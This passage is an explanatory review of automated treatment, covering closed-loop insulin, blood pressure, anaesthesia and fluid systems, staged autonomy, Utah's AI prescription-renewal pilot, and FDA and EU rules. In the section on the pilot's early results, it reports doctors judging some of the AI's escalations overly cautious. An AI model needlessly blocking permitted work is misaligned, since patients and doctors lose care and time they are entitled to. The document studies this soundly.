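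All of these trials measured the variable the software controlled, often with the same kind of sensor that guided the pump. The Control-IQ trial also found an improvement in HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over two or three months, so the benefit wasn't just an artefact of the sensor. Doctors have good evidence that lower HbA1c means less damage to the eyes and kidneys, but these trials were far too short to show that directly.

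### Fully automatic insulin in 2025 and 2026

In January 2026, Lal and colleagues wrote that no regulator had yet cleared a commercial automated insulin delivery system for use without meal announcements. Some people already used open-source systems this way. The CLOSE-IT trial tested one of those systems and found that adults who stopped announcing meals for 12 weeks spent 66% of the time in their target glucose range, compared with 69% for those who kept announcing them. After adjustment, time in range was 2.2 percentage points lower without announcements (confidence interval 6.2 points lower to 1.7 points higher), which met the trial's standard for non-inferiority.

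MiniMed, formerly Medtronic's diabetes business, has tested an algorithm called Vivera in 24 adults over three three-week phases. Bellini (2026) reports in *Diabetes Dialogue* that participants' time in range was 82.3% when they announced every meal, 73.8% when they announced none and 76.7% when they chose whether to announce. Their glucose was below 54 mg/dL for only 0.2–0.3% of the time in every phase. Announcing no meals therefore reduced time in range by about two hours a day, with no visible increase in dangerous lows. The participants had excellent control to begin with, so people who often forget to announce meals might lose less time in range, or even gain some.

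MiniMed (2026) still described its fully closed loop as investigational in November. Insulet, another pump maker, has begun a trial of up to 350 adults with type 2 diabetes and plans to apply for US clearance in 2027.

Meals are difficult for the loop because it detects them late. Ibrahim, Beneyto and colleagues (2026), in *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery*, reviewed 69 studies of algorithms that handle unannounced meals, many of them tested only in simulation. The algorithms typically took 25 to 40 minutes to detect a meal. Insulin under the skin also acts slowly, so glucose has already climbed by the time the dose takes effect, and a large late dose can cause low glucose a few hours later.

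A person who announces a meal gives the software information that its sensor can't yet detect, but doesn't approve anything. Other closed loops in hospitals could use human input in the same way. For example, a nurse could enter that a patient is about to be turned or has started to bleed, without having to approve each dose.

### Blood pressure, anaesthesia and fluids

In a randomized trial by Desebbe and colleagues (2022), 40 patients received noradrenaline for two hours after heart surgery, from either a closed-loop system or nurses. Their blood pressure was too low 1.4% of the time with the closed-loop system and 12.5% of the time with nurses. This is strong evidence that the system controls blood pressure better, but the trial was too small and short to show whether it reduces kidney injuries or deaths.

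Closed-loop anaesthesia shows a similar pattern. In a study of 242 patients, Puri and colleagues (2016) found that a brain-activity index stayed near its target about 81% of the time with a closed loop and 55% with manual control. Joosten and colleagues (2020) measured an outcome that patients would notice, thinking and memory, in a randomized trial of 90 patients aged 60 or over. The automated group had three loops at once, for anaesthetic drugs, fluids and ventilation. A week after surgery, the median score on a 30-point test had dropped by one point in the manual group and hadn't changed in the automated group. One point is a small difference, and the trial can't show which loop was responsible.

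One argument for automating fluids is that clinicians often don't follow the protocol. *A Pilot Study Assessing a Closed-Loop System for Goal-Directed Fluid Therapy* reports that even in studies designed to assess these protocols, their use ranged from 60% to 87%. Software can follow a protocol regardless of what else is happening in the operation. In *Fluid resuscitation based on dynamic predictors of fluid responsiveness*, Rinehart, Alexander and colleagues (2011) asked 20 anaesthesiologists and trainees to manage a simulated patient who lost two litres of blood. A week later they repeated the case, but a closed loop secretly controlled the fluids and ignored their fluid orders. The loop intervened earlier than they had.

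*Closed-loop assisted versus manual goal-directed fluid therapy during high-risk abdominal surgery* (Rinehart, Lilot and colleagues, 2015) compared patients on a closed loop with similar patients whose fluids clinicians had managed by hand. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Perioperative Planning and Management of Liver Resection*, the closed-loop patients spent more of the operation in the target state, in which extra fluid would do little to increase the heart's output. The researchers didn't assign patients at random, and the outcome was again the variable that the system controlled.

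For fluids, the value of the target itself is also doubtful. OPTIMISE II, a 2024 trial of about 2,500 patients having major abdominal surgery, found that adjusting fluids to the heart's output didn't reduce infections after the operation. If meeting that target doesn't help patients, a machine that meets it more reliably won't either.

### The same kind of controller as an adviser

Nearly all of these trials both replace a clinician's judgement with an algorithm and remove the approval step. To separate the two effects, researchers need a group in which the algorithm only advises. Hundeshagen, Kramer and colleagues (2017) included such a group in *Closed-Loop and Decision-Assist Guided Fluid Therapy of Human Hemorrhage*, an experiment on volunteers who lost blood under controlled conditions. They concluded that the closed loop and the advisory algorithm both reached the treatment goals more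 efficiently than fixed doses from a formula.

This suggests that much of the benefit came from the algorithm rather than from acting without approval. But the experiment favoured advice, since someone was there to act on it straight away. On a ward where nobody sees the advice for 20 minutes, the closed loop would have a larger advantage. The study also can't show what happens in severe shock, because there are ethical limits on bleeding volunteers.

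At least one system designed as a full closed loop is now sold as decision support. Avital and colleagues describe a fluid system that its inventors tested in several clinical trials. Edwards Lifesciences bought it in 2014 and sells it as Acumen. Of the seven systems that the review classed as full closed loops in 2022, only RenalGuard had reached clinical trials, and it follows a single rule, replacing fluid at the rate the patient passes urine. Avital and colleagues explain that regulators generally find decision support easier to approve, although it relieves clinicians of less work. The products on sale are therefore poor evidence of which mode is safer.

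### What happened to Sedasys

Sedasys was a machine from Johnson & Johnson that gave propofol, a fast-acting sedative, during colonoscopy and upper endoscopy. It monitored the patient's oxygen, breathing and heart, and regularly prompted the patient to squeeze a handset. If the patient responded slowly or stopped breathing properly, the machine reduced or stopped the drug. Much like the early insulin pumps, it could lower the dose by itself but not raise it.

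The FDA rejected the machine in 2010 and approved it in 2013 for healthy adults, on condition that an anaesthesia professional was immediately available. In the main trial, of about 1,000 patients, those sedated by the machine had less trouble with low oxygen and recovered faster than those who received older sedatives from a clinician. Johnson & Johnson stopped selling it in 2016 because of poor sales.

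Sedasys left the market for commercial reasons, not because of a safety recall, though people sometimes cite it as proof that automation failed in anaesthesia. Other plausible reasons for its poor sales include opposition from anaesthesiologists and the light sedation it was approved for, which didn't suit every endoscopist.

Its approval doesn't settle the safety question either. The two groups in the trial received different drugs, so the better results may have come from propofol rather than the machine. The machine treated about 500 patients, and even if none had suffered a serious injury, the true injury rate could still have been as high as one in 170. Hospitals would have had to use the machine widely to measure that rate, and few did.

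### The features that make autonomy acceptable

The successful loops all work toward a target that a sensor can measure, quickly detect whether the last dose worked, and can give only a limited dose. Engineers know enough about how the body responds to test the controller on simulated patients, and there is a reasonably safe state to return to if the loop fails. The table compares two closed loops with a language-model agent that orders antibiotics.

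| Feature | Insulin pump | Noradrenaline loop | Antibiotic agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable target | Glucose | Blood pressure | No single number |
| Fast feedback | Partly, as insulin acts slowly | Within minutes | Often two or three days |
| Bounded doses | Yes | Yes | Only if the ordering software enforces them |
| Known model | Good, except for meals and exercise | Fairly good | Good for many drugs, poor for the agent |
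| Safe fallback | The usual background dose | A steady rate, with a clinician nearby | Hand back to a doctor |

Insulin pumps still need a person's help with meals, because feedback is slow and the model lacks a key input. Noradrenaline has no fallback that is safe for long, so a clinician has to stay within reach. An automated loop can therefore lack one of these features if a person makes up for it.

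The antibiotic agent lacks too many of the conditions that let other automated treatments act without approval. A patient's temperature may fall because the drug is working, because they took paracetamol, or because they are getting worse. If the agent chose the wrong drug, two days could pass before anyone knew. The ordering software can limit the dose and which drugs the agent can order, but the harm depends mostly on whether the drug suits the patient.

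The agent is also much harder to test. A blood-pressure controller takes in one or a few numbers, so engineers can test it on thousands of simulated patients and find where it becomes unstable. A language model reads the whole record, and an oddly worded note could change what it orders in a way no test covered.

Delay is also usually a weaker reason to skip approval here, because a change of antibiotic can usually wait ten minutes, while a noradrenaline dose can't. Some antibiotic doses are urgent, such as the first dose for a patient in septic shock. Those cases are a reason to get a doctor to the patient quickly or to write a narrow standing order, but they don't justify letting an agent order any antibiotic for anyone.

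A narrower agent, such as one that replaces potassium in intensive care, could come closer. Staff there often measure a patient's potassium every few hours and replace what is missing. A hospital could set a target range, limit the size and speed of each dose, and block further doses until there is a new result. This setup has most of the features in the table, but a fixed rule could do the dosing at least as well as a language model and would be far easier to test. The language model would be more useful before dosing starts, for example by finding a note about failing kidneys and proposing a lower dose limit. A clinician could approve that limit once, and the fixed rule could then control the doses without further approval.

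## Widening a system's authority in stages

Insulin pumps could withhold insulin on their own before they could add it, so people could see how the limited version performed before relying on the fuller one. Staged autonomy makes this a deliberate procedure. A hospital or regulator widens a system's authority step by step, and each step depends on evidence from the previous one.

### From full review to sampling

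Suppose a clinic wants software to renew prescriptions for blood pressure drugs. It could widen the software's authority like this:

1. The clinic defines the task and its limits. The software may renew three named drugs at the current dose, for adults who have had a kidney test in the past year. Everything else goes to a doctor.
2. Before the first case, the clinic writes down what evidence would justify promotion, meaning a move to looser supervision, and what would reverse it.
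3. A doctor reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
4. The software sends renewals straight to the pharmacy, and a doctor checks every one within a day. This is retrospective review, a clinician's check of an action after it has taken effect.
5. The doctor checks only a random sample, perhaps 10%.

The biggest change comes when renewals start going straight to the pharmacy. Until then the software acts only when a person activates it, so a doctor who finds a mistake can prevent it rather than just limit the damage. If a doctor spots a wrong 90-day renewal the next morning, the patient may have taken one tablet or none, but a check the next morning would be useless after a large dose of morphine. Retrospective review therefore suits actions that are reversible and do harm slowly. It also needs a deadline, since checking a 90-day renewal after three months is too late.

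Reviewers who check a 10% sample never see nine out of ten mistakes. Sampling can protect later patients by showing that the software has got worse, but it does very little for a patient whose renewal nobody checked.

### Pass marks and triggers

The clinic should choose the pass mark before it has any results, because people who have spent a year installing software usually want it to succeed. If doctors then agree with the software 88% of the time, those people can easily decide that 88% is good enough.

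The clinic should also work out how often a bad system would pass by luck. Suppose it gives the software more authority if doctors find no serious error in 250 renewals. Software that makes a serious error once in 500 renewals would pass 61% of the time. The chance of passing falls to 29% at one error in 200 and 8% at one in 100.

Demotion returns a system to closer supervision, and suspension stops it altogether. Reasonable triggers include:

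- a serious error, or more minor errors than the clinic agreed to tolerate
- a new version of the model
- a new drug or a new group of patients
- the loss of a data source, such as laboratory results
- a backlog of cases that doctors should have reviewed

Most of these triggers don't require evidence of harm. A new version of the model, for instance, may be better than the old one, but the clinic has evidence only about the old one.

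A trigger based on errors needs a number too. Suppose the clinic suspends the software after two serious errors in 200 reviewed cases. This rule has a 91% chance of stopping software that makes serious errors in 1 of every 50 cases, and a 6% chance of stopping software that makes them in 1 of every 500. But if doctors review only 5% of cases, 200 reviewed cases represent 4,000 renewals, in which the worse software would have made about 80 serious errors. A clinic that reviews only a sample therefore also needs reports from patients, pharmacists and hospitals.

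### Monitored approval

A clinic learns whether software deserves more authority through monitored approval, which means recording and checking the system's proposals, the clinician's approvals and the results. A clinic that requires approval without this monitoring can go years without finding out.

Suppose the software proposes renewing a diuretic, a doctor approves, and six weeks later the patient is hospitalized with dangerously low potassium. The approval log shows only that the doctor and the software agreed, so someone has to compare the log with the hospital record to see that both may have been wrong. The clinic should also check some proposals that doctors refused. Ideally, the person checking is not the doctor who made the decision.

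This takes work, and the results arrive slowly. But without them, the clinic can measure only how often doctors agree with the software, and it would be giving the software more authority because doctors tended to click "approve".

### A scope of practice and a safety case

In November 2026, Liu and Liu proposed two documents that would tie a system's authority to evidence. An automation scope of practice records what the system may do and under what conditions. An autonomy safety case links that authority to evidence from the particular deployment and describes the remaining risks.

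For the blood pressure software, the scope of practice would list the three drugs, the rule against changing doses and the need for a recent kidney test. The safety case might include the results of the first 250 reviews and evidence that laboratory results reliably reach the software. It might also describe a remaining risk, such as patients forgetting to mention a new drug. If the laboratory link later failed, the evidence would no longer support the software's authority, and the clinic would have to withhold renewals or return them to a doctor.

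This approach is attractive because authority depends on conditions that someone can check now, rather than on a test the software passed earlier. It is still only a proposal, and Liu and Liu state that their examples don't establish that delegated action is safe. They say independent evaluators still need to assess whether the scheme is feasible, how much work it creates and how it affects care. The party that wants the authority will often write the safety case too, so somebody else should review it.

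### How Utah's renewal pilot works

The best-documented attempt to widen a language-model system's autonomy in stages is in Utah. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) describes it as the first state-approved US programme in which an AI system can legally take part in decisions about prescription renewals. The company Doctronic offers AI health advice and video visits with doctors. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily waive rules to let a company test a product, an arrangement called a regulatory sandbox.

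The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). The parties signed it in October 2025, despite the word "draft" in the title. It lasts 12 months and can be extended once, by up to 12 more. It covers 192 drugs, including birth control and treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The AI may renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a drug, change a treatment plan or renew controlled substances, such as opioids.

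A renewal goes through these steps:

1. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old prescription label.
2. The software checks a national pharmacy database. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, it passes the case to a doctor.
3. The software asks what the drug is for, whether it is working, and about side effects, allergies, other drugs, recent illness and laboratory tests.
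4. It either recommends renewal or escalates the case, meaning that it hands the decision to a doctor.
5. The pharmacist can see that an AI produced the renewal and can refer it to a Doctronic doctor.

The patient can also ask for a human review at any point. Supervision then loosens in three phases:

| Phase | Patients | Review by doctors |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal decision, before the renewal goes to the pharmacy |
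| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal decision, afterwards |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month, plus quarterly and yearly reviews |

The outline follows the staged procedure closely but omits some important parts. The agreement names measures for each phase, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no pass mark for any. One measure, the share of requests that the AI approves, would improve if the AI became less cautious. For phase two, the agreement requires retrospective review but gives no deadline.

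The agreement also lists no events that would automatically send the system back a phase. The state can end the agreement at any time and for any reason, but officials can respond to a problem only if they notice it. Doctronic has to report patient harm only when it becomes aware of it, and a patient who has a bad reaction may well go to a hospital that never contacts the company.

### What the first 250 counts

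Published accounts differ on how long doctors must approve every renewal. JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* puts the limit at 250 renewals for each class of drug, and Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) puts it at 250 requests for each group of medicines. Fierce Healthcare's *Utah tests AI for routine medication refills through regulatory relief program* puts it at the first 250 refills overall.

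Under the signed agreement, phase one covers "the first 250 patients processed through the system", with no separate count for each kind of drug. The state can amend the plan in writing, so this rule could change.

The drug list has nine groups, so requiring 250 requests in each would mean 2,250 reviews before every group had moved to the next stage. Spreading 250 patients across 192 drugs gives about 1.3 patients per drug. Most of those patients will be on common drugs, so the AI could start renewing some drugs without prior approval before a doctor had reviewed any of its decisions about them. A separate count for each group would fit the risks better, because success in renewing allergy tablets is weak evidence that the AI can safely renew blood thinners.

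### The first five months and the 97% figure

Utah published early results in May 2026. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, they wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The AI escalated the remaining 28% of cases. Doctors considered 69% of these escalations appropriate and the rest overly cautious.

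For every 1,000 cases, that works out roughly as follows:

| | Doctor agreed | Doctor disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 655 | 65 wanted more information |
| AI escalated the case | 193 | 87 thought the AI too cautious |

An unnecessary escalation takes some of the patient's time and some of a doctor's. The more serious disagreements are the 65 cases in which a doctor wanted more information, because in later phases renewals like these would go to the pharmacy before any doctor had seen them.

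Doctronic has publicly claimed 97% agreement with doctors, a figure based on a more generous count. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, a second doctor reviewed the case when the first asked for more information, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate.

Out of 100 recommended renewals, the first doctor accepted 91. The second doctor reviewed only the other nine and accepted about six, so the second review could only raise the total, in this case to 97. Suppose the second doctor had reviewed all 100 and also objected to nine, including the three that both rejected. The other six objections would have been to renewals the first doctor accepted, leaving 85 that both accepted. The acceptance rate would then be 97% if one approval is enough and 85% if both are required.

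Doctors often disagree with each other. According to slides from the State of Utah, reviewers agreed with Doctronic's AI about as often as they agreed among themselves. Some of the 9% must reflect ordinary differences in caution rather than mistakes by the software.

### The October figures and the current phase

Nonalgorithmic reports later, less favorable figures. Doctronic gave them to the state, the Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained them, and the radio station KUER published them on 22 October. From January to September, patients made 2,317 requests, and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them. In 13 of the reviewed renewals, both doctors disagreed with the AI and raised safety concerns.

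Fewer than 600 of 2,317 is under 26%, far below the 72% from May. The two figures probably have different denominators. For example, the October total might include requests that patients abandoned or that involved drugs outside the list. Still, the October figure suggests that the service is less automatic in practice than the May figure implies.

If the 13 cases were all among the fewer than 600 that the AI completed, both doctors objected to more than 2% of them. That doesn't conflict with the company's claim of no adverse events, since doctors had to approve every renewal and could stop these 13. But it is a good argument for keeping prior approval, because in phase two the same renewals would have gone to pharmacies before a doctor reviewed them.

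The pilot appears to have still been in phase one in October 2026. In July, an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), said that doctors were reviewing every order and that the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon. Seven months into the pilot, Doctronic co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that there were still "doctors in the loop". Origo's Hungarian news report *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) also says that every renewal still required approval in October.

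The pilot has almost certainly passed 250 patients, since otherwise each patient would have made more than nine requests. So the state evidently doesn't move the system to the next phase automatically at 250, which is to its credit. The agreement's first 12 months also ended in October, apparently before the state had tested either of the later phases.

### The rule of three

How much could 250 patients show, even if everything went well? If each case has a probability *p* of a serious error, the chance of seeing none in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The largest *p* that is still plausible at the usual 95% confidence level is the one that makes this chance 5%:

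$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The rule of three gives an upper limit on the true rate of serious errors when none have been observed. After 250 cases without a serious error, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%. After 1,250 such cases, the total for phases one and two, it could be as high as about 0.24%. In both cases, it could also be zero.

Whether a serious error rate of 0.24% is acceptable depends on the type of error and the number of patients. At 100,000 renewals a year, that rate would produce 240 serious errors. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would require about 30,000 cases without a serious error. The pilot handled 2,317 requests in nine months, and at that pace, reaching 30,000 would take almost ten years.

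The limit is also optimistic, because it holds only if reviewers notice every serious error. If they notice only half, which is plausible given how often clinicians miss an AI's mistakes, the limit after 250 cases doubles to 2.4%.

The first 250 patients are far too few to show that the system is safe for particular drugs. The list of 192 drugs includes five that prevent clots. If patients were spread evenly across the list, six or seven of the 250 would be taking one of those five. With so few cases, the true rate of serious errors could be more than a third even if doctors had found none.

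Some harms also take time to appear. Suppose the AI renews a blood thinner for a patient whose kidneys are slowly failing, so the drug builds up in the body. The patient may not bleed for weeks. A doctor who reviews the case the next day sees the same reassuring answers the AI received and marks the renewal as appropriate. Finding such cases requires following patients closely for months rather than relying on complaints that happen to reach the company.

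### Agreement with the company's own doctors

The agreement figures have a more serious problem than sample size, because the reviewers judged each renewal on information the AI had gathered. If the AI didn't ask about a new symptom, or the patient forgot to mention a hospital stay, the reviewing doctor would have had the same incomplete information and would probably have agreed with a mistaken renewal.

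The reviewers also work with Doctronic, which benefits when they agree, though they may be conscientious. The state has since begun an outside check, but Nonalgorithmic notes that the check relies on ten volunteer clinicians rather than an official auditor.

A better test would give a sample of requests to independent doctors who had each patient's full medical record and couldn't see the AI's recommendation. Their decisions would show how often the missing information mattered. The same doctors could judge a sample of ordinary renewals from Utah clinics to measure how often human doctors make mistakes, which we need to know to tell whether the AI is better or worse.

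The evidence from before the launch doesn't fill these gaps. In its proposal, Doctronic cited a study of 500 urgent-care video visits in which its AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. Several of the company's people wrote the study, and treating a new complaint is a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a drug.

### The medical board's call for suspension

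The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the pilot after it had started. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed a letter on 20 April calling for the pilot's immediate suspension. The board argued that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the patient, adjust doses safely and check for side effects and interactions. Without this review, it warned, patients could stay on outdated or poorly chosen treatment for months or years.

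Members had already raised concerns with the AI office's director in March, according to KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program*. They objected to renewals for patients nobody had seen and to some of the drugs on the list. The chair, Alan Smith, feared that nothing would change "until we have some deaths".

State officials replied the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). They refused to suspend the pilot, arguing that a licensed doctor was reviewing every renewal, so the pilot already met the standard of care. They added that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, that the company must show consistent safety before phase two, and that the state could modify or cancel the pilot. They also invited the board to help review the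 data.

The reply is a fairly good defence of phase one, when Doctronic resembles an ordinary telehealth service with an unusually thorough questionnaire. It is a much weaker answer to the board's main objection, which is about what happens once doctors stop approving each renewal.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about the same time, reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated its disagreements with doctors as "minor-to-moderate risk" at worst. An outside security test had found potential weaknesses that someone could deliberately exploit, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

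The criticism led to changes. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) proposed removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, from the list. For three of the clot-preventing drugs, it proposed screening questions about bleeding before each renewal, current laboratory results, and a doctor's visit after about 90 days. Later state slides list one drug removed and clearer rules for others. Restricting individual drugs is a sensible alternative to suspending the whole program, since the evidence against flecainide has little bearing on allergy tablets.

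The memorandum also describes the list as excluding drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. This is hard to reconcile with the list's inclusion of levothyroxine, a thyroid drug that requires blood tests for safe use, or with the memorandum's requirement for laboratory results.

### Access to care

The main argument for the pilot is that many people struggle to see a doctor. The memorandum cites an estimate that 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and new patients may wait weeks or months for an appointment. It also cites an estimate linking failure to take prescribed drugs to about 125,000 US deaths a year.

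That last number shows why renewals matter, but it doesn't measure what the AI could achieve. Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting the prescription, which includes cost as well as missing refills. Many other patients have the drug and don't take it. In spring 2026, the state said it didn't yet have robust evidence of benefit.

Access also explains why the state didn't require Doctronic to obtain every patient's medical record. That requirement would exclude people who have no regular doctor, and they may need the service most. The AI office instead recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or book a free video visit, and that it record the reason if they declined. The office pointed out that doctors often renew prescriptions with little individual review, and that Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill without the prescriber's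 authorization. But it conceded that the comparison is incomplete, because pharmacists talk to patients face to face and past test results matter most in long-term illness.

The access argument supports AI-assisted renewals more strongly than it supports removing the doctor's approval. Patients can often request a renewal days before they run out, so an hour's wait for a doctor usually does no harm, unlike an hour's delay in adjusting a blood-pressure infusion. The main drawback of approval is the time it takes doctors. At two minutes per review, 100,000 renewals a year would take about 3,300 hours, or roughly two full-time doctors. That time seems well spent if it stops even a few hundred bad renewals, though doctors who approved renewals all day would probably catch fewer of them.

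### Objections to the design

The legal scholar Michelle Mello criticized the pilot in a *JAMA Health Forum* commentary. According to Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), she objected that the pilot launched with little evidence of performance and no plan for independent evaluation or publication of results. The state has since published some results and begun outside checks, so the second complaint is partly out of date. Another objection still stands, which is that doctors use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in, and a patient who renews online may miss a blood pressure check or a cancer screening.

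Mello also warned of "scope creep", in which a vendor changes an accepted product without facing the same scrutiny again. There are already signs of pressure in that direction. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more of the cases where it had been too cautious, and Pavelle hopes to add injectable drugs. A retuned system would approve cases that the present one sends to doctors, so the present system's record wouldn't cover them. The state says it isn't rushing to reduce overcaution. It should also require a new full review after any such change, at least for the kinds of case the system would newly approve.

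Bressman (*AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, 2026) objects to letting companies define their own benchmarks and study performance after deployment. He would have a central authority set common standards, as national bodies do for doctors, and test for problems such as invented facts and excessive agreement with the user before any patient relies on the system. His proposal is compatible with staged autonomy, since junior doctors also work under supervision that loosens as they gain experience. The disagreement is mostly about who sets the standards and how much testing comes first. National standards could take years, but Utah could have published numerical pass marks before it enrolled anyone.

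In an August 2026 *JAMA Internal Medicine* article described by Nonalgorithmic, Jaiswal and colleagues identify what may be the most serious flaw. Public documents don't show that the AI has access to laboratory results or doctors' notes, and "rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see". An AI that asks every question correctly can still renew a drug for a patient who doesn't know that their last kidney test was abnormal. More cases won't fix this, and neither will more reviewers if they have only the information the AI has. The state's plan to encourage record sharing would help patients who agree to it. For other patients, the safest limit is to exclude any drug whose safe renewal depends on a recent test.

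Utah has also begun to apply staged review to a harder task. Origo reports that a second company, Nolla Health, has an AI that can write first-time prescriptions for certain acne treatments using photographs of the patient's face. Doctors initially check its prescriptions before they are issued, and some of those checks may later take place afterward. The risks are limited because the treatments are topical and the patients are adults with mild or moderate acne. But Doctronic's results provide almost no evidence about whether an AI can diagnose acne from a photograph, so Nolla's system needs its own evidence before doctors stop checking prescriptions in advance.

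## Legal duties and liability when a machine proposes and a clinician approves

Utah could waive its own rules for Doctronic, but not federal law. Under federal law, developers who leave the final decision to a clinician can sometimes avoid medical device regulation altogether. In the European Union, the limits on automated decisions don't apply when a clinician genuinely makes the decision. An injured patient can also sue a clinician who approved the action. Developers therefore have legal reasons to include an approval step, whether or not the clinician catches many mistakes.

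### When decision support is not a medical device

The FDA regulates software intended to diagnose or treat disease as a medical device. In 2016, Congress exempted some decision support through the 21st Century Cures Act. Software is exempt only if it meets all four of these criteria:

1. It isn't intended to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from a sensor system.
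2. It is intended to display, analyse or print medical information.
3. It is intended to support or provide recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It is intended to let that professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on it.

*Clinical Decision Support Software* (FDA, 2026), guidance issued on 6 January and corrected on 29 January, explains how the FDA applies the test. The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth criterion by naming the intended users and patients, listing the inputs, and describing in plain language how they built and tested the algorithm. The software should also show the relevant facts about the patient and flag any missing or corrupted data. Software for urgent decisions fails this criterion because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for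 its recommendations. The FDA adds that automation bias gets worse under time pressure.

The 2022 version of the FDA's guidance was stricter. Software failed the third criterion if it gave one specific recommendation or a risk score for a specific disease. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), critics argued that some of the conditions had no basis in the statute. The FDA now says it won't enforce device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. It also moved time pressure from the third criterion to the fourth. According to the National Law Review, the agency had defended some of its older positions as recently as January 2025.

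The change removes a reason to pad a sensible recommendation with options no reasonable doctor would choose, which had frustrated some doctors in the sepsis study by Sivaraman and colleagues. But the developer is the first to judge whether only one option is appropriate. The software is also still legally a device, so the FDA could resume enforcing the rules without a new act of Congress.

### A risk score, a prepared order and a pump pause

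The table applies the test to four functions. The first two are examples from the FDA's guidance, and the results for the other two are an interpretation of the same criteria.

| Function | Avoids images and signals | Only handles medical information | Supports a clinician's decision | Leaves time to review the basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score for future heart risk | Yes | Yes | One output, but the FDA won't enforce | Yes |
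| Alert from hourly oxygen and heart-rate readings | No | No | No | No |
| Draft order for a routine antibiotic | Yes | Yes | One output, but the FDA probably won't enforce if only one drug is appropriate | Yes, if it shows its basis |
| Automatic opioid pause | No | No | No | No |

The FDA regulates some risk scores as devices but not others. The one in the table, which uses the patient's weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test, would become a device if it predicted a heart problem within the next 24 hours. A sepsis alarm is also a device, even if it reads only the ordinary record and only notifies a clinician. A report-only system therefore isn't automatically exempt, and the breathing alarm for the opioid patient isn't exempt even before anyone connects it to a pump.

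How the FDA treats software that prepares an order depends on the data the software uses and how soon the clinician has to respond. The FDA doesn't intend to enforce device rules against software that suggests a specific antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. It would probably treat software that drafts an order for the same drug the same way. It wouldn't do so for the proposal to halve a morphine infusion, because that proposal came from continuous breathing data and the nurse had only minutes to respond. Software that can release the order by itself does more than support a recommendation, whatever data it uses.

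The pump pause is the easy case, since the software acts on a sensor signal before any clinician can review its reasons.

The exemption makes sense for reminders and guideline searches, whose basis a doctor can check in seconds. It is harder to defend for a language model that gives convincing reasons for wrong answers. In the dermatology experiment described earlier, physicians who had time and could see the sources still gave up many correct answers. The statute's fourth criterion depends on what the software is intended to make possible, so a developer can meet it even if clinicians catch few errors. The FDA says developers may need usability tests in some cases, but these would be more reassuring if they measured how many planted errors users caught.

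### What the FDA asks of closed loops

The FDA expects evidence that a device can adjust treatment safely if it does so without a clinician's approval. Its 2023 guidance, *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology*, makes recommendations for devices that measure a patient's state and change the treatment themselves. Developers should show that the controller remains stable in patients who respond very differently to the same drug, and that it handles delays and sensor faults. They should define the fallback modes and what triggers them. If they rely on simulated patients, they need to show that the simulation is credible for that purpose.

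Developers should also study the people who use the device. A nurse who doesn't understand what the device is doing may take over too late, or when it is working well.

None of this requires a person to approve each dose. The recommendations aren't binding, but a company that ignored them would have to satisfy the FDA another way. This route is much more burdensome than the exempt one, which helps explain why companies have sold capable controllers as advisers.

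US law also lets a developer submit a plan for future changes along with its application and then make those changes without applying again. Removing the clinician's approval step, however, would probably require a new application, because it changes who decides on the treatment. That would suit staged autonomy, since the FDA could examine the evidence when the software starts to act alone.

### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

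In the EU, software can be a medical device even if a clinician makes the decision. In *Snitem and Philips France* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that software that uses a patient's data to detect drug interactions and excessive doses can be a device even though it doesn't act on the body. In the US, the FDA lists interaction warnings among the software functions that can be exempt from regulation as medical devices.

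Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, most software that informs treatment decisions is in class IIa or higher, so an independent body must assess it. Closed-loop treatment systems are in class III, the strictest class. Automated external defibrillators are also in class III, although many deliver a shock only when a rescuer presses a button.

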